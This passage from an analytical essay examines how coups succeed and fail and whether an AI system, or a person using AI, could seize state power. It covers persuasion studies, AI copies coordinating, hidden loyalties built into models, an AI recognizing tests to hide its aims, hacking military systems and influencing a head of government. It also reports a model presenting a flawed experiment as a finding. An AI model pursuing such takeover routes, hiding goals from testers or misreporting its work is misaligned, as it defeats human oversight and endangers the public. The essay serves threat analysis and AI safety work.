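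Journalists can tell a whole country within minutes that soldiers are at the parliament, which helps everyone else coordinate. Uncovering a hidden plan takes them much longer and usually requires an insider to talk. Judges, legislators and reporters who can stop a usurper can also, in ordinary times, obstruct a government that is doing what voters asked. Would-be autocrats complain of such obstruction, sometimes fairly, to justify weakening the courts, the legislature and the press.

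### Penalties from abroad

Foreign penalties are meant to reduce B, the value of power to those who seize it, in the plotter's formula, C / (B + C). Suppose that B and C are both 1 and that foreign recognition makes up half of B. If the plotter is certain he would lose recognition, his threshold rises from 50 to 67 percent. If he sees only a one-in-five chance of losing it, the threshold rises only to 53 percent.

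The African Union has the strictest written rules. They require it to suspend any member whose government took power unconstitutionally, and Article 25(4) of its charter on democracy bars coup leaders from running in the election meant to restore constitutional rule. Dersso and Shewadeg count 11 coups in nine African states from 2020 to December 2025. The union suspended all of these states except Chad, where the military installed the late president's son in 2021.

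It has not enforced Article 25(4) against coup leaders who became candidates.

| Country | Seizure of power | Its leader wins an election | African Union's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | April 2021 | May 2024 | Never suspended it |
| Gabon | August 2023 | April 2025, with about 90% | Lifted the suspension |
| Guinea | September 2021 | December 2025 | Lifted the suspension in January 2026 |

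Africanews' *Guinea* (2026) reports that the African Union praised Guinea's election as a success, although opposition candidates complained of widespread irregularities and a civil society group called it a "charade". Dersso and Shewadeg conclude that the union has made coups rewarding again, since officers can now expect to keep power and recognition if they organize an election.

Hosoi argues that the African Union responds to coups more consistently than is commonly thought. He finds that since 2007 it has rarely punished coups in which the military did not act alone, and that it has lifted sanctions after elections or transitions under civilian leadership. This makes its behavior more principled than it looks, but not a better deterrent, because a general who can predict the conditions for readmission can plan to meet them.

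The record since 2020 is poor. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why aren’t sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* reports that the average number of coups a year in Africa rose from a low of 0.8 to 1.8 in 2023, and that sanctions did not prevent second coups in Sudan, Mali and Burkina Faso. Outside pressure did not permanently restore the old leader in any of the nine countries. Sudan's generals reinstated the prime minister after a month, but he resigned six weeks later. These failures cannot show how many officers the rules deterred, because there is no record of coups that nobody attempted. Coups had become rarer in Africa after the union's rules took effect in the early 2000s, but the Cold War rivalries that once encouraged them had also faded.

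Statistical work offers slightly more support for penalties. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) argues that hostile reactions at home and abroad shorten the rule of leaders who come to power in coups. It finds tentative evidence that the reactions of other states mattered most during the Cold War and those of international organizations afterward.

Sanctions that weaken a junta may make another coup more likely. *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État* (Langer 2024) studied 156 countries from 1972 to 2013 and found that, after the Cold War, Western sanctions raised the chance of a coup in the following year by 1.7 percentage points. Rulers under sanctions have less money to keep officers loyal. Most of these sanctions were not penalties for coups. Western governments also tend to sanction regimes that are already in trouble, so the sanctions may not have caused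 all of the increase. Isolation can also push a junta toward other patrons. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left West Africa's regional bloc in January 2025 and rely on Russia for military help.

Outsiders have done better when they were willing to use force. Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave. West African troops crossed the border in January, and he went into exile two days later. When soldiers attempted a coup in Benin in December 2025, Nigerian aircraft attacked them the same day. The Institute for Security Studies lists the Gambia with Niger in 2010, Mali in 2012 and Burkina Faso in 2015 as cases where military threats and dialogue worked together. After Niger's coup in 2023, the regional bloc threatened to invade, but the African Union did not support it and the junta stayed in power. It is easy to threaten force against a small country whose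 neighbors agree with each other, but few countries fit that description.

### What the defenses assume

Plotters have always needed other people, who may reveal the plot. If each person who knows about it has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, ten people will keep the secret 82 percent of the time, but a hundred will keep it only 13 percent of the time. Because plotters need many people, the authorities have a chance to act before the attempt begins, and many people have a chance to refuse once it does.

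Some defenses depend less on early warning than others. A strike can defeat plotters who kept their plans completely secret, as long as they need the strikers' work, but an election cannot stop a seizure that takes one night. The table lists what each defense needs to succeed.

| Defense | Many people needed | Secrecy hard to keep | Time to respond | Rulers dependent on the ruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
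| Rival forces | Plotters must defeat or recruit several forces | Helps, since any commander they approach may report them | Hours | Only on armed men |
| Soldiers' refusal | Nobody can carry out the orders without many soldiers | Helps little, since soldiers can refuse on the night | Minutes to hours, if the order is clearly illegal | Heavily, on soldiers |
| Refusal by officials, workers and the public | A country needs millions of people to run it | Not needed, since resistance starts after the open attempt | Days | Heavily, on work, taxes and administration |
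| Courts, legislatures, elections and the press | Officials must carry out rulings and count votes | Essential for reporters who expose plots early | Hours for a legislature, days to months for a court, years for an election | On officials and voters who care what is legal |
| Penalties from abroad | Not needed | Not needed | Hours for troops nearby, months or years for sanctions | On foreign money and recognition instead |

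## What an AI could learn from so few cases

An AI system that tried to overcome these defenses would have few cases to study. Plotters have made roughly 500 to 900 open coup attempts since the Second World War, depending on the definition. By comparison, Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, learned from about 40,000 games that included the players' messages.

The European cases show how little a small sample can establish. Plotters there succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts, or 33 percent. If their true chance of success had been 10 percent, they would still have succeeded four or more times in about one of every 40 such samples, and a true chance of 65 percent would have produced four or fewer successes about as rarely. The range from 10 to 65 percent is called a 95 percent confidence interval. On this evidence, a coup in Europe could be much less likely to succeed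 than one elsewhere, or somewhat more likely.

Worldwide, 245 of 491 coup attempts succeeded, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is narrow, at about 45 to 54 percent. But a plotter needs to know the odds in one country at one time. Dividing the sample by five regions, three periods and two levels of rank leaves 30 groups, with an average of about 16 attempts each. If 8 of the 16 attempts in a group succeeded, the interval would run from about 25 to 75 percent.

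Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every attempt as independent. Venezuela's 13 failures probably had some causes in common, so we can learn less from them than from 13 failures in 13 different countries. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases per country and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same country. If 500 attempts were spread evenly across 100 countries and r were 0.25, they would provide as much information as 250 independent attempts.

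Many records are also vague. Powell and Thyne could not match 139 alleged coups to a particular event, because the earlier lists left out the day or month. One list records a single successful coup in the Dominican Republic in 1961 without giving its date, while others give three different dates in that year.

Most of the attempts took place during the Cold War, and some of their lessons no longer apply. In 2016, for example, coup plotters in Turkey captured the state broadcaster, but the president still got on the air.

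### How well people and machines forecast coups

Political experts are generally poor forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 of them over about two decades and reported in 2005 that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Coups should be especially hard to foresee because the ruler can see the same warning signs as the experts and arrest the plotters, so the coups that go ahead will often be the ones the ruler missed.

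Statistical models have done better with broader kinds of upheaval. The best-known come from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics the CIA commissioned in the 1990s to study revolutionary and ethnic wars, genocides and sudden collapses of government. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and other members published a model that used only four facts about a country: its type of political institutions, its infant mortality, whether many of its neighbors had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. The model distinguished countries that would become unstable from those that would stay stable two years in advance, with over 80 percent accuracy.

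A model that is right 80 percent of the time would be less useful for predicting coups than it sounds, because coups are rare. Suppose it is right about 80 percent of the countries that will have a coup attempt in the coming year and 80 percent of those that will not. Of 160 countries, about six will have an attempt, and the model will flag five of them. It will also flag about 31 of the other 154, so only one warning in seven will be correct. A simpler rule is to flag every country that had an attempt in the past year. Powell estimates that such a country has a 38 percent chance of another, so the rule's warnings would be right more often, but it would miss every country without a recent attempt.

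CoupCast, a system at the University of Central Florida, estimates each month how likely a coup is to overthrow each national leader. *Predicting Regime Change*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how researchers built it using data on economies, infant mortality, election schedules, and leaders' ages and military backgrounds. The models had only about 600 coups to learn from. The researchers trained some of the models on data from 1950 to 1974 to predict coups in 1975, then added the 1975 data to predict 1976, and so on to the present. Two types of model did about equally well alone and much better together.

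In 2021 CoupCast predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali, and soldiers took power in both. Those two correct predictions are weak evidence of its accuracy without a count of the false alarms. One Earth Future, the nonprofit that managed CoupCast until that year, handed it over to the university partly because the nonprofit's head had come to doubt that the forecasts could have much effect on policy.

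Models also go out of date. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the task force's 2010 model on other periods and found that its accuracy peaked between 1995 and 2004, the years its creators had used to check it. It did relatively poorly after that, and not only because of the Arab uprisings of 2011. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar trouble. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, an AI that learned from every coup since 1950 would still have to work out which patterns hold today.

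### Forecasting a coup and bringing one about

Someone who could forecast coups perfectly might still have no idea how to carry one out. Infant mortality predicts coups well because it reflects living standards and the quality of government, and a leader's age may help CoupCast estimate a country's risk. But neither would help a plotter work out, for example, which brigade commander will change sides.

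People can carry out coups that no outsider could have forecast. Plotters know who has agreed to join and on which night they will act. General Tiani, who led Niger's 2023 coup, knew far more about it than anyone could have learned from a statistical model. So the poor record of coup forecasting is only weak evidence that an AI would fail at seizing power. That evidence is stronger for an AI that knows only what outsiders know than for one with private information from inside the government.

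### The case that sparse data is a barrier

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns and the experts get long practice with clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players have both, but people who want to seize a state have neither, because they can't practice. They usually learn within days whether they have won, but they learn whether they will keep power only after years, and they never find out what a different plan would have achieved.

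Secrecy also makes past coups hard to learn from. If expectations decide coups, the important facts are what a few dozen officers believed on a particular night, and their later accounts are unreliable. No record could show how Soviet soldiers would have responded to a final order to attack in August 1991, because that order was never given.

An AI might also get only one attempt at a takeover, whereas a chess program can play again a second after losing. A failed attempt would make people more careful with similar systems.

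The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general version of this argument in 2025. They think that chance limits performance on some tasks more than lack of intelligence does, and that skilled people already perform close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

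Human plotters also have few cases to learn from, which weakens the argument that this shortage would hold back an AI. Most have never carried out a coup before, and about half of their open attempts succeed. But they have spent years getting to know the officers whose support they need. A colonel who knows nothing about coup statistics may still know that the commander of the next battalion hates the defense minister. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that doesn't know the people it must win over.

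Uncertainty also wouldn't stop every AI from acting. A plotter who is unsure of the chance of success can still compare a best guess with the threshold C / (B + C). Suppose the plotter thinks the chance is between 10 and 65 percent, with a best guess of 35. A colonel with a threshold of 50 percent should not attempt a coup. An AI that expected to lose almost everything by waiting might have a threshold of 10 percent. Sparse data would make its plan worse, but it should still act, even if the true chance is at the bottom of the range.

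Governments have the same few cases to learn from, and none of them is an AI takeover. But governments can practice openly, by running drills and paying people to attack their own systems, while an AI trying to hide its intentions cannot.

### How much one coup can teach

The historical record contains more information than the number of coups suggests. The outcome of an attempt with even odds gives one bit of information, so 500 outcomes give 500 bits, enough to store about 60 letters of text. Singh's interviews alone lasted 300 hours, or more than two million words at an ordinary speaking speed. Unlike any scholar, an AI would have time to read them along with every published memoir, trial transcript and declassified cable, in every language, and notice where two accounts of the same night contradict each other.

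Two million words about Ghana are still mostly about seven coup attempts. Singh and Rabinowitz know the same facts about the 1967 attempt but disagree about what those facts mean. A better reader might settle some of these disputes, but not the ones that depend on what an officer would have done in a situation that never arose. Memoirs are also a biased sample, because plotters whom the government shot did not write any, and those who won had reason to credit their own skill.

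Theory helps by letting cases from one place count as evidence about another. Suppose an AI decides that the record outside Europe is worth as much as 20 extra European attempts, half of them successful. Adding these to the actual 4 in 12 gives 14 in 32, or 44 percent. This estimate would change less with each new case, but the choice of 20 depends on how similar the AI thinks Europe is to everywhere else, and 12 attempts are far too few to check that. The AI could get the number from a good theory of coups, but relying on a bad theory would make it confident in a wrong estimate.

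Kokotajlo argues that a newcomer can win with very little data, citing the conquistadors, who knew almost nothing about their targets when they arrived. But he attributes their diplomatic skill to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century sailing around Africa, taking ports and building forts. He accepts that no AI would have comparable experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. He had little evidence for that in 2020, though experiments on persuasion now provide some.

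### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for British policies in text conversations with online participants, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how much each group of persuaders changed those ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
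|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The AI did almost twice as well as the canvassers, even though the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI also raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser. This counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, although giving a few pence to charity is only slightly against a person's interests.

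The experiments also suggest that the AI won by supplying more arguments, rather than by understanding its listeners better. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Supplying more arguments would help less with an officer who has a few minutes to decide whether to obey an order.

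Persuasion is also easier to study than coups. An experiment can include thousands of conversations and record the result of each immediately, while nobody can run thousands of coups to find the best strategy. The researchers could therefore tell the AI to use a strategy that earlier experiments had found most effective.

The participants also risked nothing by changing their minds. The undecided commander in the earlier example joins a coup only if he thinks it has more than a 71 percent chance of success. If an AI could raise his estimate by 13 points, he would change sides only if he already put the chance above 58 percent. This is only an illustration, because agreeing with a policy is different from believing a coup will succeed, but it shows why an average effect of this size could matter a great deal when officers are wavering and very little when they are not.

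The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among the people whom the researchers reached again. That decline would be a problem for a leader who wants to keep the public's support for years, though not for a plotter who needs it for one night.

Most of this research pays people to sit through an argument, whereas in ordinary life they can change the subject. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also used survey experiments, with 19,145 people, and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

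*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. Over eight weeks, it argued against some voters' views of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. The covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

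This is partly because 40 percent of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. On the fuller measure of opinion, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations across the whole group. If all of it came from the 60 percent whose conversations did mention basic income, the effect on them was about 0.06, still a sixth of the 0.36 from an open conversation. Passing remarks therefore seem to persuade much less than sustained argument, even when people read them.

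An AI that had to hide its purpose could mostly make only passing remarks, while one that argued openly for a coup would give every listener something to report. An AI that bluntly raised a subject for no apparent reason would also risk being noticed. In May 2025, people soon noticed when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

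### Games of strategy

The board game Diplomacy resembles a coup more than most games do. Seven players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so each has to guess who will keep a promise. In 2022 the AI system Cicero played 40 games online against people and scored more than twice the human average. In 2025 Alexander Duffy and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models can play without special training, though their models played against each other.

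AI systems have also improved quickly at single-player games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models now win more than nine in ten runs of the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* at its base difficulty, after having trouble beating it half a year earlier.

These results show skill at planning and, in Diplomacy, at negotiating. But both games have fixed, written rules, and a player who loses can start again. Coup plotters can also be arrested before they act, a risk that Diplomacy players don't face. So although the results are good evidence that an AI wouldn't be helpless with sparse data on coups, they do little to show that it could plan a whole one.

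### Rehearsing on simulated people

An AI that cannot practice on real officers might practice on simulated ones. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human at chess by playing 44 million games against itself. It could do this because the rules of chess are known exactly, so a move that wins a practice game also wins a real one. An AI would learn the right lessons from simulated coups only if the simulated people behaved like real ones.

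A small error about the people involved can reverse the predicted outcome of a coup. An example that the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978 was about rioters, but it applies equally well to officers. In a group of 100 officers, one will join a coup whatever the others do, another will join once one officer has joined, a third will join once two have, and so on up to 99. The first officer brings in the second, the second brings in the third, and all 100 join. But if the officer who needed one companion actually needs two, nobody follows the first. A simulation that got only that officer wrong would have predicted that all 100 would join.

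Granovetter's chain is unusually fragile, and an AI could protect itself by testing plans on thousands of slightly different simulated armies and choosing a plan that works in most of them. This helps with errors that vary from one simulation to the next, but not with an error that they all share, such as the assumption that officers will believe a message they would in fact recognize as false.

Simulations of people are more accurate for some questions than for others. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews to build simulations of about 1,000 Americans. The simulations predicted these people's answers to a general survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But few officers would give such an interview, and none could say reliably what they would do during a coup if they might have to shoot a colleague.

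War games give less encouraging results. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but could be more aggressive, and the discussions they simulated were unrealistically harmonious. It made no significant difference whether the models were told to play pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Newer models are much better at reasoning about opponents. In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne, three of them played rival leaders in nuclear crises, tried to deceive each other, and thought carefully about what the other side believed. But none of them ever chose to give way, which human leaders sometimes do. An AI that rehearsed against such opponents could end up misjudging when people surrender.

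Rehearsal misled the researchers in the covert persuasion experiment. Velez and colleagues tested their chatbot's instructions extensively beforehand, partly by replaying real conversations from the same participants to see how often the chatbot would bring up basic income. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. Because the experiment was still running, they were able to add news stories and suggested questions about the economy to raise the number.

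### Open-ended judgment

An AI would also have to judge whether its simulations were any good. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has tested this kind of judgment on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65 percent of the criteria that the group applies to its employees. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models. An AI that made the same mistake with simulated officers would draw a false conclusion about the real army from a flaw in its simulation.

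A second round, in November 2026, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, though Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came closest. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by people. These habits are a serious weakness in a planner with no outside feedback.

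This weakness may not last long. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its tests because a model could already do it acceptably most of the time. But Epoch's staff can point out what is wrong with a chart, and developers can use such corrections to train the next model. Nobody can correct a plan to seize a state in the same way, because its success depends on officers and officials who have not yet decided what they would do.

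## Where the comparison between human plotters and AI holds and fails

Some coup plotters have won with poor plans because of the advantages they started with. Successful plotters usually had an office or a command, some recruits, enough secrecy to get the coup started, and armed force. Afterward, the people they meant to govern accepted them. An AI system acting for itself lacks most of these advantages, but a person using AI may already have several and could use AI in place of the others.

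| What plotters had | An AI acting for itself | A person using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Office or command | Lacks it, though it may do the work of people who have it | AI cannot supply it, but can extend its reach |
| Recruits | Copies may replace them, if the copies cooperate | AI workers may replace them |
| Secrecy | Needs no accomplices, but its developers can test it | Needs fewer accomplices |
| Armed force | Lacks it, unless it can control machines or persuade armed people | AI could replace soldiers once armies automate |
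| Acceptance afterward | Lacks it, and would probably need a human to front for it | Matters less if AI does the country's work |

### Office and command

Insiders such as defense ministers and chiefs of staff succeeded in about three quarters of their coups, while other officers succeeded in fewer than a third. An AI system has even less standing than those other officers. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so it has only the authority he gives it.

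An AI system can still gain influence by doing an official's work. If it drafts a minister's orders, it affects their content, since few ministers read everything they sign. That influence lasts only as long as the minister keeps using the system. Nobody has a duty to obey the software, whereas a defense minister who announces a coup can count on thousands of people who are used to obeying him.

AI cannot give a person an office either, but it could make an existing office much more powerful. An American president directs about two million civilian employees but can follow the work of only a few. A speaker in a discussion published by Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, points out that managing the executive branch consists largely of memos, emails and meetings. AI that could do this work for months at a time, with hundreds of thousands of people, would let a president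 control the branch in detail. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained every earlier expansion of presidential power and that AI removes them. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a version of this argument that compares AI to the telegraph and the railroad, which let central governments control distant territory.

### Recruits

A colonel planning a coup has to approach other officers one at a time, and any of them may refuse or report him. A leader with advanced AI might not have to recruit people this way. Forethought calculates that by 2030 AI companies could run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. The copies would work about five times as many hours as people, so they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion employees. Even if each copy needed a thousand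 times as much, they could do the work of 5 to 50 million people, more than any army has.

Human supporters also restrain leaders who are already taking over a country. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that such leaders need an ideology their followers can believe, and that officials with ethical standards may resist the worst policies. AI workers would carry out the same instructions with far less resistance.

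However, Forethought warns that a ruler with enough AI workers could replace even the closest allies. Allies who foresee this have good reason not to help, just as presidential guards resist plotters who would probably disband them. People who are told about the plot may therefore be harder to recruit for an AI-enabled coup than for an ordinary one. A president who presents AI as routine modernization avoids this problem, because the people who install the software need not know they are helping with a coup.

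An AI acting for itself could use its own copies as recruits. A general cannot assume that his officers agree with him, but copies of one system have the same training and probably much the same goals.

### Do copies escape the coordination problem?

In Singh's theory, officers join the side they expect other officers to join. Copies of an AI system might not have to guess, since each could predict the others from its own reasoning.

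In the earlier example of the ten battalions, the outcome depends on eight undecided commanders, each of whom values a government that survives with his help at 10 and a coup that succeeds with his help at 6. With human commanders, either side can win, depending on what each commander expects the others to do.

Now suppose that copies of one AI system command the eight battalions, with the same payoffs and the same information. Each copy can expect the other seven to do whatever it does. Each gets 6 if they all join and the coup succeeds, or 10 if they all back the government and the coup fails. So they back the government, no matter what the plotters announce on the radio. If their payoffs favored the plotters instead, they would all join.

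The result then depends on the copies' goals rather than their expectations. Plotters could not bluff such an army, but anyone who controlled its training could decide the outcome in advance. A mistake in training could also decide the outcome, even without a human plotter.

Real copies would have different information. One may be writing code while another manages supplies, their users give them different instructions, and a copy that receives a signal to act may suspect that it is a test. The more their situations differ, the more they have to guess about each other, as officers in a coup do.

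However, copies of an AI could be dangerous even if only some of them coordinated. Davidson suggests that a tenth of the AI systems in an automated army could win while the rest did nothing.

### Secrecy

In the earlier example of a plot, cutting the number of people who know about it from a hundred to ten raises the chance of keeping it secret from 13 to 82 percent. A plotter who could replace the other ninety with AI would therefore be much harder to catch, as long as the AI did not report the plot.

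An AI acting for itself need not tell anyone its plans, but its developers can do something no government can do with a colonel: run the same system through thousands of situations and read what it writes in each. If it revealed a hidden aim in only one situation out of a thousand, 5,000 independent tests would have a more than 99 percent chance of exposing it. This assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, and it might not if it recognized the tests.

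The leader of an AI company who built hidden loyalties into a system would also risk later discovery. Davidson told AXRP that somebody might keep a copy of the system and find the loyalty five years later with a better test. Employees might also run their own tests, and there would be records of the training. He still expects deliberate hidden loyalties to become possible before an AI can hide goals it acquired by accident, because a large research effort could work on the deliberate kind, whereas an AI with accidental goals would have to hide them without practice.

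A president who wants AI systems' obedience needs less secrecy because, as Davidson notes, a head of state can demand their loyalty openly and claim a legal right to it.

### Armed force

An AI system has no body, so it can use force only through people or machines. One way to control machines is to hack the computers that run them. Of the abilities that matter for seizing power, hacking has probably advanced the most.

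In April 2026, an AI model became the first to take over a small, weakly defended practice network at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Cotra points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that AI systems can now find so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to fix them fast enough.

The evidence on persuasion and planning is more mixed. In experiments, AI was almost twice as persuasive as professional canvassers, but none of the models Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for employees.

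A small, weakly defended practice network is a much easier target than an army's computers should be. Even an intruder who broke into a general's computer would not control the army. The intruder could read orders and perhaps forge them, but soldiers who received a strange order could telephone headquarters. Hacking can replace armed force only where computers control weapons without a person in between.

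An AI could be dangerous even if it had no chance of taking power. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that a model could be very good at tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether each step helps a larger plan. It might then carry out harmful steps in a hopeless power grab. Human plotters also overrate their chances, but a colonel who plans badly seldom has world-class skill at one part of the plan. Taylor expects AI systems that misjudge their chances to become dangerous before those that judge them well.

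A person using AI could gain armed force legally if armies replaced soldiers with machines. Forethought describes a scenario in which a country rushes to deploy military robots as tension with a rival grows. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict. Davidson thinks an army that simply obeys the president clearly goes against the design of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text, written long before robots, makes such an army illegal.

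Companies could also gain force they have never had. Davidson told AXRP that he knows of no arms manufacturer that used its weapons to take over the state that bought them. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and it would have to conspire with the competitors who supply the army's other weapons. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and one dominant AI company might have no competitors whose help it needed. Businesses have, however, helped overthrow weak foreign governments. The banana trader Samuel Zemurray paid for an armed expedition that helped bring down the government of Honduras in 1911.

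However, Davidson expects a future army to use hundreds of specialized AI systems to control different equipment, rather than a crowd of identical robots. He also expects people or other AI systems to review the designs. He does not know whether a company could make all these systems secretly obey one person, and thinks the technical difficulty gives some hope that a company's coup would fail.

### Acceptance afterward

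Plotters who hold the capital still need a country that works. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it handed power back to civilians. He thinks very powerful AI could change this by replacing people who refuse to cooperate.

But AI would have to replace people nearly completely. A ruler whose AI could do 60 percent of the country's work would still need people for the other 40 percent, which might include running the power stations. The few people who remained in essential jobs might even gain bargaining power.

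An AI acting for itself would need public acceptance as well as obedient workers. People usually accept a new government because it has a flag, an army and a claim to the state, and many would refuse to be governed by a machine. The AI would therefore have a strong reason to leave a human ruler in office, at least until it controlled enough of the economy to do without one.

### The case for expecting AI-enabled coups

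Forethought combines several of these changes into an argument that a very small group could seize even an established democracy:

1. AI systems will surpass the best human experts at skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.
2. Armies and governments will use such systems in place of people, and leaders could make these AI workers loyal to themselves alone.
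3. People who build AI systems could give them hidden loyalties that are very hard to detect.
4. A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.
5. Therefore a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power.

In a summary of the report, Forethought compares the coup argument with a simple argument for AI takeover. In both, people develop superhuman AI. In the takeover argument, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in the coup argument, a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them.

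The coup argument doesn't need all three of loyal workers, hidden loyalties and exclusive access. Davidson thinks loyal AI workers could be enough for a president, who would not need a brilliant strategy once the army's robots obeyed presidential orders. He is much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. Its most obvious use would be to work out how to get loyal systems into the army and government.

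The premise about superhuman skills was the most speculative in April 2025, when the report said AI would need abilities far beyond those of existing systems. Progress since then has made it more plausible, but much more so for hacking than for running a government or commanding an army. The premise about loyal workers depends on choices people have not yet made. Armies could buy AI systems that put obeying the law first, and officers and legislators have reasons to insist on this. But a president who wanted personal control would start with more influence over those choices than anyone else.

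On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent and called the number "very made up". He gives roughly the same probability to an AI takeover.

He reached his estimate by separating steps he considers likely from steps he does not. He thinks it likely that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI, that the government could gain control of how they use it, and that some leaders will want more power. He is less sure that a leader would do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into the AI, or that the plan would work. If two such steps each had a 40 percent chance, the chance of both would be 16 percent, which he treats as roughly in the range of 10 percent.

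He added that the true figure might be higher because there are two routes, one through a company and one through the government. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 19 percent. His method therefore allows any answer from about 10 to 20 percent, and even those numbers depend on guesses about steps nobody has observed. His reasoning is more useful than his estimate because it shows what would change his mind, such as effective checks on company leaders.

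### The route through a head of government

A head of government already has most of what plotters need: the highest office, command of the army, and a public that accepts orders from that office. This suggests that the easiest way to gain permanent power, for people and AI systems alike, is through a head of government.

To seize power, the leader would mostly need opponents to hold back, as in a self-coup. Rapid progress in AI would probably create emergencies, and in emergencies officials expect the executive to act quickly. A leader who took control of the strongest AI systems to protect the country from a foreign rival might believe this was part of the job, and most officials might agree. Courts would need months to object, and voters might have to wait years. If AI systems had replaced enough soldiers and officials by then, the leader could ignore both.

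Lawfare similarly hypothesizes that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy prevents it. The reasons include greater use of emergency powers, automated law enforcement and more persuasive propaganda.

Anyone without an army can either build one or influence the person who already commands one. Building one is slow, expensive and hard to hide. An AI that gained a president's trust could influence troops, budgets and data centers without controlling any of them directly. The president might look like an ordinary leader consolidating power in a crisis. In 1945, General MacArthur similarly chose to govern Japan through its emperor and ministries.

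Choi Soon-sil held no office in South Korea but gained power through an old friend, President Park Geun-hye. She edited Park's speeches and used the connection to extract large donations from companies. In October 2016 journalists obtained a tablet with government documents on it. Huge protests followed, and by March 2017 Park had lost the presidency. Choi's influence depended entirely on Park and ended when people found out about it.

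An AI would have the same weakness, because it would have to keep one person's trust while other advisers, relatives and rival AI systems competed for it. The persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded after several months. A president could also stop using the AI, and would have a strong motive to do so after learning that it had goals of its own. The argument is therefore more convincing when the one seeking power is a president rather than an AI.

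In June 2026, the American government showed how much control a president can have over access to AI. It used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, and allowed them back less than three weeks later, on July 1. This was not a seizure of power, but the newsletter Nonzero warned that a president with this authority could use the strongest AI for repression while keeping it from rival centers of power.

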